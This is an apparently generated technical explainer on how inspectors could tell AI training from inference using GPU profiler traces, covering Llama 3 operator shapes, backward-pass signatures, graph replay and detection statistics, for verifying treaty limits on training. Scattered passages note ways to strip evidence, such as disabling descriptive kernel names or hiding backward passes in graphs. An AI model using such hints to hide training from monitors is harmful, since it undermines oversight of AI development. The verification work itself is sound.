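# GPU kernel and operator signatures of training, prefill and decode

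## What training and serving run on a GPU

Large language models are trained and served on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many arithmetic operations in parallel. A data centre can use the same GPUs for both. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until it predicts text well. Serving, or inference, uses the finished model to answer requests without changing those numbers. Some proposed international agreements would restrict large training runs and allow inference, so an inspector would have to tell which of the two a set of chips is doing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and write that monitoring the chips "starts with discerning" inference from training. Their treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations,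 require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and cap further training of existing models at 10²³. Operators could keep running existing services such as ChatGPT.

The idea of checking such rules at the chip is older. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally log copies of the model held in their memory, so that inspectors could later work out which training runs had used them. Shavit conceded that there was "no straightforward way" to tell a training job from unrelated work such as climate modelling, though inference looked like an easier case. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest sorting workloads into development and everything else when a rule covers only AI development. This would show how much computing went to development, and inspectors would then have to verify only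 that part in detail. For most of the rules they consider, a split into training and inference is too coarse, partly because developers now use inference to generate training data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the boundary may become unreliable as inference itself yields more capability. The distinction is therefore useful for one fairly narrow purpose, which is also the purpose of the Scher draft. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, start from all three proposals and reduce the distinction to the yes-or-no question of whether someone is using a monitored GPU for training.

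### Kernels, operators and the parts of a model

A kernel is a program that the host computer launches as one unit on the GPU. For example, a kernel might multiply two matrices or add two lists of numbers. Most people who write training code call operators, which are named operations in a framework such as PyTorch, and the framework launches one or more kernels for each. A profiler, a tool that logs what a GPU runs and when, can list both operators and kernels.

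The running example is Llama 3 8B, a model with about eight billion weights that Meta released in 2024. It is small enough to work through by hand, and it has been profiled in both training and serving. *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) profiles its training on eight AMD GPUs. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) profiles a version of it being served on NVIDIA chips.

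The model's input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and each token covers an average of 3.94 characters in a sample of English, according to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The first operator replaces each token with a vector, which is a row of 4,096 numbers from a table. The vector then passes through 32 layers with the same structure. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers in that table and in the matrices inside the layers.

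Each layer begins with a normalization, which rescales the token's vector to keep the typical size of its entries steady. Three projections, which are multiplications by weight matrices, then turn the vector into a query, a key and a value. The query is split into 32 heads of 128 numbers each. The key and the value have 8 heads each, so every key-value head serves four query heads. Meta chose this arrangement, called grouped-query attention, to speed up inference and reduce the memory it needs.

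Attention is the part of the layer in which tokens exchange information. For one query head q, with the keys K and values V of all the tokens up to and including the current one, it computes

softmax(q·Kᵀ / √128) · V

The product q·Kᵀ gives one score for each of those tokens. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and these are used to compute a weighted average of the values. A fourth projection combines the outputs of the 32 heads into a single vector of 4,096 numbers, and another operator adds that vector to the layer's input.

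The feed-forward block follows a second normalization and processes each token separately. Two projections, gate and up, each widen the token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 14,336. SiLU, a simple nonlinear function, is applied to the gate's output. An operator then multiplies the result by the up projection's output, entry by entry, and the down projection brings the width back to 4,096. The layer ends with another addition. After the last of the 32 layers, a final normalization and one more projection produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

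| Multiplication in each layer | Width in | Width out | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query projection | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Key and value projections, each | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4.2 million |
| Attention output projection | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Gate and up projections, each | 4,096 | 14,336 | 58.7 million |
| Down projection | 14,336 | 4,096 | 58.7 million |

That makes 218 million weights per layer, about four-fifths of them in the feed-forward block. The 32 layers hold 7.0 billion, and the token table and the final projection add another billion. A GPU multiplies by matrices of the same sizes whether it is training Llama 3 8B or serving it, but the number of tokens that go through at once and what happens afterwards differ.

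### One training step

Kurzynski and colleagues used training batches of one to four sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or two of about 8,000. The whole training text is known in advance, so the forward pass can send every token of a batch through all 32 layers together. An attention mask keeps each position from using later ones, so a single pass over 4,096 tokens yields a separate prediction at every position.

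The GPU then computes the loss, a single number that measures how bad the predictions were. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, that position contributes −log p, which is about 0.1 for a confident correct prediction (p = 0.9) and about 4.6 for a poor one (p = 0.01). The loss is the average over all positions.

The backward pass then computes a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. If the gradient is 0.2, raising the weight by a tiny amount raises the loss by about a fifth of that amount. The computation runs from the loss back through layer 32 to layer 1 and applies the chain rule at each operator. It needs intermediate results from the forward pass, so a training job has to keep these in memory or recompute them. Rahman and Tajdari estimate that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward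 pass.

Last, the optimizer step changes the weights. In its simplest form the rule is

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, is a small number. The optimizers that developers actually use keep extra running averages for each weight, but they too go through every weight and nudge it. Where many GPUs train one model on different pieces of text, they combine their gradients before this update. A developer may also add up the gradients of several forward and backward passes and only then take an optimizer step, so the two don't always alternate one for one.

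In measurements by Kurzynski and colleagues, the backward pass took the most time, followed by the forward pass, while the optimizer took little. A brief recording can easily miss the optimizer phase because it is short, but this is the phase that changes the weights.

### One served request

Suppose a user sends the served model a 1,000-token prompt and gets back a 200-token answer. In the first phase, prefill, the GPU runs all 1,000 prompt tokens through the 32 layers together. This closely resembles a training forward pass, except that the GPU stores each layer's keys and values in a key-value cache (KV cache) and needs a prediction only at the last position, because the prompt tokens are already known.

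Sampling then picks the first token of the answer. The program can take the most probable token or, for more varied answers, draw one at random according to the probabilities. The random draw makes inspection slightly harder. Baker and colleagues list it among the things that keep an inspector from reproducing an inference run exactly, and they suggest that operators record the random seeds.

Decode produces the rest of the answer, one token per step. In the first step, the new token goes through all 32 layers alone. In each layer, its query attends to the cached keys and values of the 1,000 prompt tokens and to its own key and value, which the job appends to the cache. Sampling then picks the next token. The answer is complete after 199 steps, which must run in sequence because each token is the input to the next step.

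Cached keys and values stay valid because the weights are fixed during serving and the mask prevents later tokens from affecting the keys and values of earlier ones. The cache is of little use in ordinary training, where all positions are processed together and the weights change at the next step. Its drawback is the memory it uses. For Llama 3 8B, each token adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 numbers (keys and values × layers × key-value heads × head size), or 131,072 bytes at two bytes per number. By the end of this request, the cache holds about 157 MB. It would be four times as large if every query head had its own key-value head.

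The split of time between prefill and decode depends on the request. Wang and colleagues fixed the answer at 128 tokens and tested Qwen2.5-7B, a different model of similar size. Decode took most of the time for short prompts, but prefill overtook it at around 2,000 prompt tokens. So a server that summarizes long documents will leave rather different records from one that writes stories, even with the same model and software. Servers also decode many requests together, so a decode step for 64 users handles 64 tokens, one from each sequence.

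### Compute-bound and memory-bound work

Decode handles few tokens at a time, which changes which part of the GPU limits its speed. A GPU has to move data from memory to its arithmetic units before it can compute with it. The arithmetic intensity of a piece of work is the number of operations it does for each byte moved. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* compares this with the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. Work above the chip's ratio is compute-bound, meaning the arithmetic takes longer than the transfers. Work below it is memory-bound, and the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. For NVIDIA's H100, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) divides 989.5 trillion operations per second by 3.35 trillion bytes per second to get a ratio of about 295 operations per byte.

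The gate projection of the running example shows where each phase falls. Multiplying T tokens by a matrix with m rows and n columns takes 2Tmn operations, a multiplication and an addition for each pairing. At two bytes a number, and if each number moves only once, the GPU moves 2(Tm + mn + Tn) bytes for the input, the weights and the output. The intensity is therefore

Tmn / (Tm + mn + Tn)

with m = 4,096 and n = 14,336. For one token this comes to 1.0. For 64 sequences decoding together it is 63, for the 1,000-token prompt 761, and for a training sequence of 4,096 tokens 1,792. The crossing point on an H100 lies near 325 tokens. Prefill and the training forward pass are both well above it, and decode is usually below.

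To decode one token for one user, the GPU must read every weight outside the token table, about 15 GB. On an H100 this takes at least 4.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic on those weights would take only 0.015 milliseconds. Batching helps because the GPU can read the weights once for many users. Singh points out that it does not help with the KV cache, because each sequence has its own. For Llama 3 8B, attention during decode therefore stays at about 4 operations per byte regardless of batch size.

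Wang and colleagues found that prefill used the arithmetic units more heavily and decode used memory bandwidth more heavily, consistent with the general pattern. The balance point varies from chip to chip, and *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) puts it at about 206 operations per byte for NVIDIA's H200. The same study measured about 8 operations per byte for multiplications in single-request decode, instead of 1, because the hardware pads a single token to a block of eight and the profiler counts the padding as work.

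Arithmetic intensity only partly answers the inspector's question. It separates decode from prefill quite well, but it groups prefill with the training forward pass. Memory-bound work also doesn't prove that a GPU is decoding, because training includes plenty of it. Normalization does little arithmetic per number, and the simple optimizer rule above does two operations for every six bytes it moves.

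The share of time that goes to matrix multiplication looks no more promising. It was about 60% of the forward and backward passes in the training runs of Kurzynski and colleagues. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* it was 57–75% of a prefill step and 65–72% of a decode step. The models and chips differ, so the comparison is loose, but the ranges overlap. An inspector has better prospects with the phases that only one workload contains. For a job that purely trains or purely serves, they divide like this:

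| Phase | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass over many tokens at once | Yes | Yes, as prefill |
| Loss | Yes | No |
| Backward pass | Yes | No |
| Optimizer step | Yes | No |
| Decode from a KV cache | No | Yes |
| Sampling of new tokens | No | Yes |

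## What a profiler trace records and when a pattern is distinctive

To find a backward pass or a decode step, an inspector needs a record of what the GPU ran. For PyTorch models, this is usually the file that PyTorch's profiler writes, which lists time-stamped events. AMD's open-source tool *TraceLens* reads these files. AMD says the tool also handles traces from NVIDIA hardware because it needs only the profiler's output.

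### From a Python call to a GPU kernel

PyTorch calls a projection a linear layer. It may also add a fixed vector, called a bias, to the result, though the projections in Llama 3 8B do not. AMD's *Performance report column reference* (2026) follows one linear layer, with a bias, through the four levels of a trace:

| Level | Event in AMD's example | What the profiler records |
|---|---|---|
| Python call | `Linear_75`, then `forward` | Name, line of code, times |
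| Operator | `aten::linear`, then `aten::addmm` | Name, times, and the shapes, number types and memory layout of the inputs |
| Runtime launch | `hipExtModuleLaunchKernel` | Name and time of the host's request to the GPU |
| GPU kernel | `Cijk_Alik_Bljk_...` | Name, start, duration, stream |

The prefix `aten` refers to PyTorch's tensor library, and `addmm` multiplies two matrices and adds a third term. A stream is a queue of GPU work whose kernels run one after another. Kernels on different streams may overlap.

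The table simplifies the record of this layer, which contains four kernels. Two `aten::copy_` operators run first, probably to convert the input and the weights to another number format, and `addmm` then launches a small kernel before the multiplication. TraceLens assigns each kernel to the lowest operator that launched it, so that it doesn't count the same GPU time under both `linear` and `addmm`.

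Operator events are the most informative because they record tensor shapes. In another of AMD's examples, an `addmm` event lists a bias of 6,144 numbers, an input of 40,960 × 1,536 and a weight matrix of 1,536 × 6,144. The multiplication takes 2 × 40,960 × 1,536 × 6,144 operations, or about 773 billion. The kernel ran for 1,884 microseconds, so the GPU was doing about 410 trillion operations per second. A treaty like the Scher draft sets its limits in operations, so an inspector could use such calculations to help check compliance as well as to identify the workload.

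The profiler saves shapes only if the `record_shapes` setting is on. AMD's *Tensor shape metadata in PyTorch profiler traces in TraceLens* (2026) lists the events that lack shapes even then. Python calls, launches and kernels never carry them. Hand-written kernels in Triton, a language for GPU programming, also lack shapes unless their developer registers the kernels with PyTorch. FlashInfer, a library that supplies attention kernels for serving, omits shapes to save time. Events from PyTorch's backward engine have no shapes, only a sequence number that links each event to its forward operator, though ordinary operators running beneath them, such as `aten::mm`, do keep their shapes. The worst gap is therefore in attention during serving, where shapes would help to separate decode from prefill.

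A kernel event in the GPU's part of the trace has no call stack. AMD's *PyTorch traces in TraceLens* (2026) explains that the profiler instead links the event to the launch on the host that caused it. An inspector can follow this link from an obscure kernel name back to the operator and the line of Python. If the link is missing, the inspector has only the kernel's name, its timing and the neighbouring kernels.

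### Operator names and kernel names

Kernel names are a poor basis for a list of suspicious activity because they vary with the hardware and software version, and one name can cover many different computations. According to AMD's *The Trace2Tree data model* (2026), the same GEMM has a kernel name beginning with `nvjet` or `cutlass` on NVIDIA's H100 and with `Cijk` on AMD's MI300. The operator name, `aten::mm` for a plain matrix multiplication, is the same on both chips, so a list of operator names would need far fewer updates.

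Operator names are not perfectly stable, though. Hugging Face's *Profiling in PyTorch (Part 1)* (2026) profiles a multiplication followed by an addition on an NVIDIA A100. Run normally, the program calls `aten::mm` and `aten::add`. With `torch.compile`, which rewrites PyTorch programs to run faster, the same calculation becomes a single `aten::addmm`, while the GEMM kernel underneath keeps exactly the name it had before. In this case the kernel name was the steadier of the two. Giving the matrices a batch dimension also changes `aten::mm` to `aten::bmm`. An inspector should treat these operators as one family, as TraceLens does when it sorts operators into categories:

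| Category | Contents | TraceLens detects it by |
|---|---|---|
| `GEMM` | Matrix multiplication | Operator name |
| `SDPA_fwd`, `SDPA_bwd` | Attention, forward and backward | Operator name |
| `CONV_fwd`, `CONV_bwd`, `BN_fwd`, `BN_bwd` | Convolution and batch normalization, both common in image models | Operator name |
| `triton` | Kernels that `torch.compile` generates | Operator name |
| `elementwise` | Additions, activations and similar work on each entry | Kernel name |
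| `reduce` | Sums, averages and the like | Kernel name |
| `multi_tensor_apply` | One operation over a whole list of tensors, as in many optimizer steps | Kernel name |
| `other` | Whatever matches no pattern | Default |

SDPA stands for scaled dot-product attention, the formula given earlier. A single `SDPA_bwd` entry gives an inspector strong evidence of gradient computation, because the name refers to the backward pass. The total for `GEMM` does little to distinguish the two workloads, since matrix multiplication takes up most of the time in both.

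When a trace lists only kernels, `multi_tensor_apply` is still recognizable, but TraceLens needs operators to detect the attention categories. A person reading the list could identify some attention kernels by name. For example, the name of AMD's own attention kernel contains `FmhaFwd`, which identifies it as forward attention.

Kernels from `torch.compile` can have descriptive names. For example, `triton_poi_fused__unsafe_view_mul_silu_2` applies SiLU and then multiplies, which is the middle of the feed-forward block. AMD's *Triton kernel performance model in TraceLens* (2026) notes that the prefix `triton_for_` covers operations over lists of tensors and typically belongs to an optimizer step. These descriptive names depend on an environment variable that was off by default in PyTorch 2.4 and 2.5 and has been on by default since 2.6. Turning it off reduces the names to `triton_0`, `triton_1`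 and so on without changing the computation, so whoever runs the job can remove this evidence.

### What graph replay removes

Decode launches many short kernels, and the host may not launch them fast enough to keep up with the GPU. A CUDA graph solves this by recording a sequence of kernel launches once and replaying it with a single request. During replay the host doesn't call the Python functions or operators again, so the profiler can't record those calls. According to AMD's *Generate a PyTorch inference performance report* (2026), the trace still lists the kernels but loses the call stacks and input shapes. An inspector then has to rely on the kernel names, which vary from chip to chip.

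The shapes and call stacks missing from a replay trace are available while the server builds its graphs at startup, because the operators then run in the ordinary way. vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models, can run the profiler during this phase and save what AMD calls a capture trace. TraceLens then matches the capture trace to the replay trace and copies the shapes and call stacks across. SGLang saves one file for each batch size because it records a separate graph for each. Neither program saves a capture trace by default, so an inspector would have to arrange it before the server starts.

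The inspector could also profile the server with graphs switched off. AMD warns that this may change how the code is compiled and therefore which kernels run, so the inspector might be profiling a program that never runs in normal service.

A trace also loses information about communication between GPUs. Yu's *CUDA Graph Kernel Annotations and Profiling* gives the example of a replayed kernel called `ncclDevKernel_AllReduce_Sum_f32_RING_LL`. An expert can still read the type of collective and the number format from the name, but the trace no longer shows the message size or which GPUs took part. PyTorch 2.15 lets developers label kernels while recording a graph. In Yu's demonstration, five replays of one transformer block put 65 kernels in a single lane, and the labels moved 40 of them to a lane for attention and 15 to one for the feed-forward block. Such labels help engineers, but an inspector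 can't assume they are accurate, because developers can write anything in them.

NVIDIA's *CUpti_ActivityGraphTrace2* describes a profiling mode that reduces tracing overhead by recording a whole graph execution as one event, with a start and end time but no kernel names.

Training can also use graph replay, so replay isn't a reliable sign of serving. Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training framework, can record the forward and backward passes of an entire training iteration as one graph, and NVIDIA's *CUDA Graph* lists a further option that does the same for the optimizer step. Using a graph can also remove a visible sign of training from the trace. PyTorch normally runs the backward pass on a separate host thread, which is easy to spot. In a forum discussion titled *Autograd process isn't available when I profile via torch.profiler*, a developer who had put the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer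 into a graph found that the backward-pass thread had disappeared from the trace, although the GPU was still training.

### Five kinds of signature

Any one level of the trace can be missing, so it helps to sort signatures by whether they depend on names, shapes, counts, order or timing.

Names are the easiest part of a trace to search for. AMD's *Analyze traces with the TraceLens SDK* (2026) summarizes a trace that includes calls to `flash_attn::_flash_attn_backward`, the backward half of a popular attention library. The name alone shows that this job computed gradients. `CompiledFunction` is less conclusive. PyTorch's *Profiling to understand torch.compile performance* (2023) says that this event appears when any input to a compiled program requires gradients, so a server might also produce it if its developer forgot to switch off gradient tracking. `CompiledFunctionBackward` is better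 evidence because it belongs to the backward pass itself.

AMD's summary also shows what shapes can add. TraceLens describes a GEMM by three numbers: M rows in the first matrix, N columns in the second, and the inner size K, over which the GPU sums. Two of the rows are:

| Operator | M | N | K | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `aten::mm` | 73,728 | 28,672 | 8,192 | 5,865 |
| `aten::mm` | 28,672 | 8,192 | 73,728 | 5,865 |

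The widths 8,192 and 28,672 match Llama 3 70B, which leaves 73,728 as the number of tokens. The first multiplication takes and returns one row per token, as a forward pass does. The second sums over the tokens and returns a 28,672 × 8,192 matrix, the size of a weight matrix, as expected of a gradient. Both have the same operator name and arithmetic intensity, so only their shapes distinguish them.

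To read shapes this way, an inspector has to know the model's dimensions, and even then two of them may be equal. Llama 3 8B has a width of 4,096, so if it is trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, the width and sequence length are hard to tell apart. Decode usually has a distinctive shape, with a single query token per sequence. AMD's *Inference performance analysis in TraceLens* (2026) notes that speculative decoding, in which the model checks several proposed tokens at once, uses more than one.

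Operator counts can help identify a workload even when individual events don't. The same SDK summary lists 8 forward and 8 backward attention calls and 126 calls to `aten::mm`. The total of 126 is consistent with 42 forward multiplications and two backward ones for each, but other mixtures could also add up to 126. Counts are most useful as ratios, which don't depend on how long the recording lasted.

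A trace of a graph replay still shows the order of events if the profiler records individual kernels. A training step runs forward through the layers and then back through them in reverse order, while every decode step starts again at the first layer. An inspector who can recognize a few operations, such as attention and the final projection, may be able to tell these sequences apart without knowing any operator names.

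Timing is available in every trace and is the noisiest of the five. When Hugging Face ran one matrix multiplication repeatedly on identical inputs, it usually took about 580 microseconds, but the mean over five runs was 1,084. Hugging Face suggests changes in clock speed, heat and power management as possible causes. The profiler also distorts the timeline. In another Hugging Face test, the GPU appeared to start about 2.5 milliseconds after the host, a delay Hugging Face attributes mostly to the profiler requesting memory for its own records. An inspector can look for a repeating rhythm in the timing but should not rely on exact durations.

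### Testing whether a pattern is distinctive

A pattern found in training does not help identify training if serving often produces it too. To check this, an inspector should cut traces of known training and known serving into windows of equal length and measure *a*, the share of training windows that contain the pattern, and *b*, the share of serving windows that do. The pattern is distinctive of training if *a* is much larger than *b*. For a signature of serving, such as reading from a KV cache, *b* should be much larger than *a*.

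The length of the window affects both numbers. By AMD's formula, a busy server handling 32 requests at a time, with answers of 819 to 1,024 tokens, processes a new prompt (prefill) in about one step in 29. The other steps are pure decode, so a window of ten steps will usually contain no prefill.

Suppose now that the inspector finds the pattern in a window of unknown origin. The probability that the window comes from training also depends on *p*, the probability the inspector gave to training beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the three:

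P(training | pattern) = *a*·*p* / (*a*·*p* + *b*·(1 − *p*))

Suppose a pattern appears in 95% of training windows and 1% of serving windows, and the inspector starts with a 10% probability that a window comes from training. Out of 1,000 windows, 100 would come from training, and 95 of those would show the pattern. Of the 900 serving windows, 9 would show it. If the pattern is present, the probability of training is therefore 95/104, or about 91%. If it is absent, the probability falls to 5/896, or about 0.6%, because only 5 of the 896 windows without the pattern come from training. The second figure assumes that the trace is complete and accurate.

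The starting probability strongly affects the result. If only 1% of windows came from training, the same pattern would raise the probability to 49%, because false alarms from the many other windows would slightly outnumber the true detections. An inspector monitoring a large fleet of chips whose operators are mostly honest would be in this position, and would need a pattern with a much lower *b*, or further evidence, before accusing anyone.

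A signature can also be strong evidence when present but weak evidence when absent. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a brief event appears in 5% of training windows and one serving window in 10,000. With the same 10% starting probability, finding it raises the probability of training to about 98%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 9.5%. This may well be true of optimizer kernels in short recordings, and longer windows would help.

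Windows from one job are not independent, so their evidence can't simply be multiplied. If a server's software launches a kernel with a misleading name, it will probably do so all day. The rates *a* and *b* therefore have to come from many different jobs, with different models, chips and software versions. The traces described so far don't provide such rates, since each shows only that a pattern can occur. To conclude with 95% confidence that *b* is below 1%, an inspector would have to examine about 300 independent serving jobs and find the pattern in none of them.

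## Backward-pass operators and kernels

The backward pass is a natural place to look for a signature of training, because nearly all language-model training needs one and ordinary serving never runs one. Some research on finished models also computes gradients, but without changing any weights. A backward pass can be hard to distinguish from a forward pass because it consists largely of the same multiplications and additions, often under the same names.

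### How autograd records and reverses a computation

PyTorch computes gradients with an engine called autograd. The developer writes only the forward pass. As the forward pass runs, autograd records each operation in a graph and saves the intermediate values needed to compute the gradients. The backward pass then works through this graph from the loss to the weights.

Red Hat (2026) uses the example y = x² + 3x + 1 at x = 2. In the forward pass, autograd records a square, a multiplication and two additions, and it saves x because the gradient of x² is 2x. The backward pass starts from 1, the gradient of y with respect to itself. The additions pass this gradient on unchanged, the square contributes 2 × 2 = 4 and the multiplication contributes 3. The gradient of y with respect to x is their sum, 7, so a tiny increase in x raises y by seven times as much.

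According to PyTorch 2.6's note on autograd mechanics, autograd rebuilds the graph at every iteration and records an operation only if at least one input requires a gradient. Developers can turn recording off with no-grad mode, which suits optimizer updates, or with the faster inference mode, which suits evaluation. A server that uses either mode records no graph for a backward pass. A call to `model.eval()` in the Python part of a trace is weak evidence of inference, because this "evaluation mode" leaves gradient tracking on and only changes layers that behave differently in training.

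A small profile in PyTorch's *Automatic differentiation package* (2016) illustrates what the backward pass adds to a trace. In each of 100 iterations, the program squares a number x and runs the backward pass. The profiler lists 100 calls each to `PowBackward0` and `AccumulateGrad`, and 200 each to `pow` and `mul`. The forward pass made 100 of the `pow` calls. The other 100 and all 200 `mul` calls ran inside `PowBackward0`, which uses them to multiply the incoming gradient by 2x. The evidence of training is the presence of `PowBackward0` and `AccumulateGrad`, since `pow` and `mul` alone would not indicate it. `AccumulateGrad` adds a finished gradient to the stored gradient of a weight.

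### Matching backward events to forward ones

Autograd numbers backward objects as it creates them, and these sequence numbers link backward events to forward ones. In the annotation mode that PyTorch describes, if a forward operator is labelled `seq=57`, the backward event labelled `stashed seq=57` computes its gradients. A matching pair is strong evidence of a backward pass. A number on a forward operator alone proves little, since it is only the number that a backward object would receive if autograd created one.

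The matching is imperfect. According to comments in the profiler's source code, each host thread keeps its own counter, and some forward functions leave the creation of backward objects to functions they call. Because the counters are separate, the profiler records the forward thread as well as the number. An engineer optimizing a particular layer may have to resolve the remaining ambiguities by hand, but an inspector checking only whether a backward pass took place can rely on the clear matches.

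Older profiles may lack sequence numbers. In the forum thread *How to obtain the corresponding relationship between forward and backward*, a developer could see many backward kernels in an exported training profile but couldn't match them to forward operators. The reply pointed to a change that added sequence numbers to the file, and to a follow-up for AOTAutograd, the part of `torch.compile` that prepares the backward graph in advance.

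All of this depends on host events. In *Performance Analysis on GPUs with Nsight Systems*, Berressem (2024) profiles a network with two linear layers and describes the unannotated result as "just a sequence of kernels", with no indication of which are forward and which backward. The tutorial solves this with annotations. An inspector with a GPU-only trace has to look for differences in the kernels themselves, and matrix multiplication is the obvious place to start because it takes most of the time.

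### The two backward multiplications of a linear layer

Let X be a matrix with one row per token, W the weights of a projection and Y = XW its output. One entry of the output is

Y[t, j] = Σᵢ X[t, i] · W[i, j]

where t is the token, i an input position and j an output position. Write dY for the matrix that holds the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry of Y, and define dX and dW in the same way. The backward pass receives dY from the layer above and has to find the other two.

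A weight W[i, j] affects output j of every token, in proportion to that token's input i. Its gradient therefore adds up contributions from all the tokens:

dW[i, j] = Σₜ X[t, i] · dY[t, j], or dW = Xᵀ · dY

Suppose there are two tokens, with inputs of 3 and −1 at position i and output gradients of 0.2 and 0.5 at position j. The gradient of the weight is 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1.

An input X[t, i] affects only its own token, but it affects every output of that token. Its gradient is a sum over outputs:

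dX[t, i] = Σⱼ dY[t, j] · W[i, j], or dX = dY · Wᵀ

The layer below needs dX to continue the backward pass. The optimizer needs dW.

For the gate projection of Llama 3 8B and a batch of 8,192 tokens (two sequences of 4,096), the three multiplications look like this, with M, N and K standing for rows, columns and inner size as before:

| Multiplication | M | N | K | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
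| Forward, XW | 8,192 | 14,336 | 4,096 | 0.96 trillion |
| Input gradient, dY · Wᵀ | 8,192 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 0.96 trillion |
| Weight gradient, Xᵀ · dY | 4,096 | 14,336 | 8,192 | 0.96 trillion |

Each of the two backward GEMMs takes 2 × 8,192 × 4,096 × 14,336 operations, because it has the same three dimensions as the forward GEMM in a different order. Training therefore runs three GEMMs of this size for every one in prefill. The same ratio holds for the other projections, which explains Rahman and Tajdari's estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

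The two-to-one ratio of backward to forward work is a count of operations in matrix multiplication, and the ratio differs for other operations. For SiLU, Berressem measured 100 microseconds forward and 128 backward with PyTorch's built-in version, and 615 forward and 1,025 backward with a naive version made of separate steps.

The ratio also falls when developers freeze part of a model. Autograd then skips dW for the frozen weights, though it still computes dX where needed to reach trainable weights in earlier layers. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, freezes all the original weights and trains small matrices added beside them. This removes the large weight-gradient GEMMs, so the backward pass takes little more compute than the forward pass.

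### Recognizing the weight gradient by its shape

Both backward GEMMs may run under the operator name `aten::mm`. Function names in lower-level libraries can be just as uninformative. For example, NVIDIA documents a multiplication function that handles both forward and gradient computation. The caller sets one flag for gradient computation, two for transposing the input matrices, and one for adding the result to an existing matrix. A trace that records only the function name would omit all four flags.

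The input gradient in the table has exactly the same dimensions as the down projection in a forward pass over 8,192 tokens, so a prefill trace will also contain this GEMM. Some other input gradients have shapes that do not occur in the model's forward pass. The final projection produces about 128,000 scores per token, and its input gradient sums over all of them. Some programs also merge the query, key and value projections into one of width 6,144, as Kurzynski and colleagues seem to have done, and the corresponding input gradient has an inner size of 6,144.

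The weight gradient differs in that its inner dimension, K, is the number of tokens, as in AMD's example with the widths of Llama 3 70B. NVIDIA's *Linear/Fully-Connected Layers User's Guide* assigns M and N differently in the forward pass, but its table also lists the batch size as K for the weight gradient, and the result has the dimensions of the weights. An inspector who doesn't know the model could distinguish the two operations by comparing batches of different sizes, because batch size changes the output size in a forward multiplication but only K in a weight gradient.

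If the number of tokens equals the model's width, the inspector may still be able to identify the weight-gradient operation from the memory layout, because it reads the activations transposed. If not, the inspector needs to check another projection or batch size.

Linear attention is a more interesting challenge, because it also sums over tokens and can run in prefill. Some newer models use it to make long texts cheaper. It leaves out the softmax, which allows the software to regroup the product:

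(Q · Kᵀ) · V = Q · (Kᵀ · V)

Like a weight gradient, the factor Kᵀ · V has a number of tokens as its inner size, and its result stays the same size however long the text is. With heads of 128 numbers, the result is a 128 × 128 state for each head, or 16,384 entries, while the weight gradient of the gate projection has 58.7 million, 3,584 times as many. Implementations usually process the text in chunks to keep later tokens from affecting earlier ones, which makes the inner size the length of a chunk. A rule that flags every sum over tokens would raise false alarms on these models, so it must also check that the result has the dimensions of a weight matrix.

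Weight gradients can't be safely identified by size alone, without their dimensions. If a LoRA matrix has an inner width of 16, its weight gradient is 4,096 × 16, or 65,536 entries, which is much closer in size to an attention state than to a full weight matrix. It can be identified by its side of 4,096, which matches the model's width.

GPTQ, a method for compressing trained models, can also cause a false alarm. It multiplies a layer's inputs by their own transpose, Xᵀ · X, which produces a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix summed over tokens, the same size as the weight gradient of the query projection. GPTQ's matrices are always square, so a 4,096 × 14,336 result is better evidence of training than a square one.

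### Attention gradients

Attention has no weights of its own, so its backward pass computes gradients for the queries, keys and values. Most training programs use FlashAttention, which avoids storing the full table of scores by processing attention in small tiles in the GPU's fast on-chip memory. For a 4,096-token sequence, the full table would have 16.8 million entries per head and take up about 1.07 GB for the 32 heads of one layer, at two bytes per entry.

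The forward kernel stores only the output O and one number L per query and head, the logarithm of the sum in the softmax. The backward kernel then recomputes the weights P from the queries and keys, tile by tile, and derives the gradients from dO, the gradient of the output:

P = exp(Q · Kᵀ / √128 − L)

dV = Pᵀ · dO

dP = dO · Vᵀ

dS = P ∘ (dP − D)

dQ = dS · K / √128

dK = dSᵀ · Q / √128

Here ∘ is entrywise multiplication, and D contains one number per query, the dot product of that query's rows of dO and O. In Llama 3 8B, the gradient for each key and value head is the sum of the gradients from the four query heads that share it.

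The forward kernel does two matrix multiplications, one for the scores and one for the weighted average. The backward kernel does five, including one to recompute the scores, so it should need 2.5 times as much compute.

Names are more helpful for attention than for the projections. PyTorch's *Template Function at::symint::_scaled_dot_product_flash_attention_backward* and *Template Function at::symint::_flash_attention_backward* document the operators for FlashAttention, and its *Function at::_scaled_dot_product_efficient_attention_backward* documents the one for an alternative memory-saving implementation. In a trace, these names have the usual `aten::` prefix. One attention computation can produce both FlashAttention events, one nested inside the other, so an inspector should count only the inner one.

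An operator's inputs can be used to check its name. Forward attention needs queries, keys and values, and the backward operator also takes the forward output, its gradient and L. If a developer renamed the backward operator but left the shapes in the trace, the extra inputs would still suggest a backward pass.

### Normalization, embedding and loss

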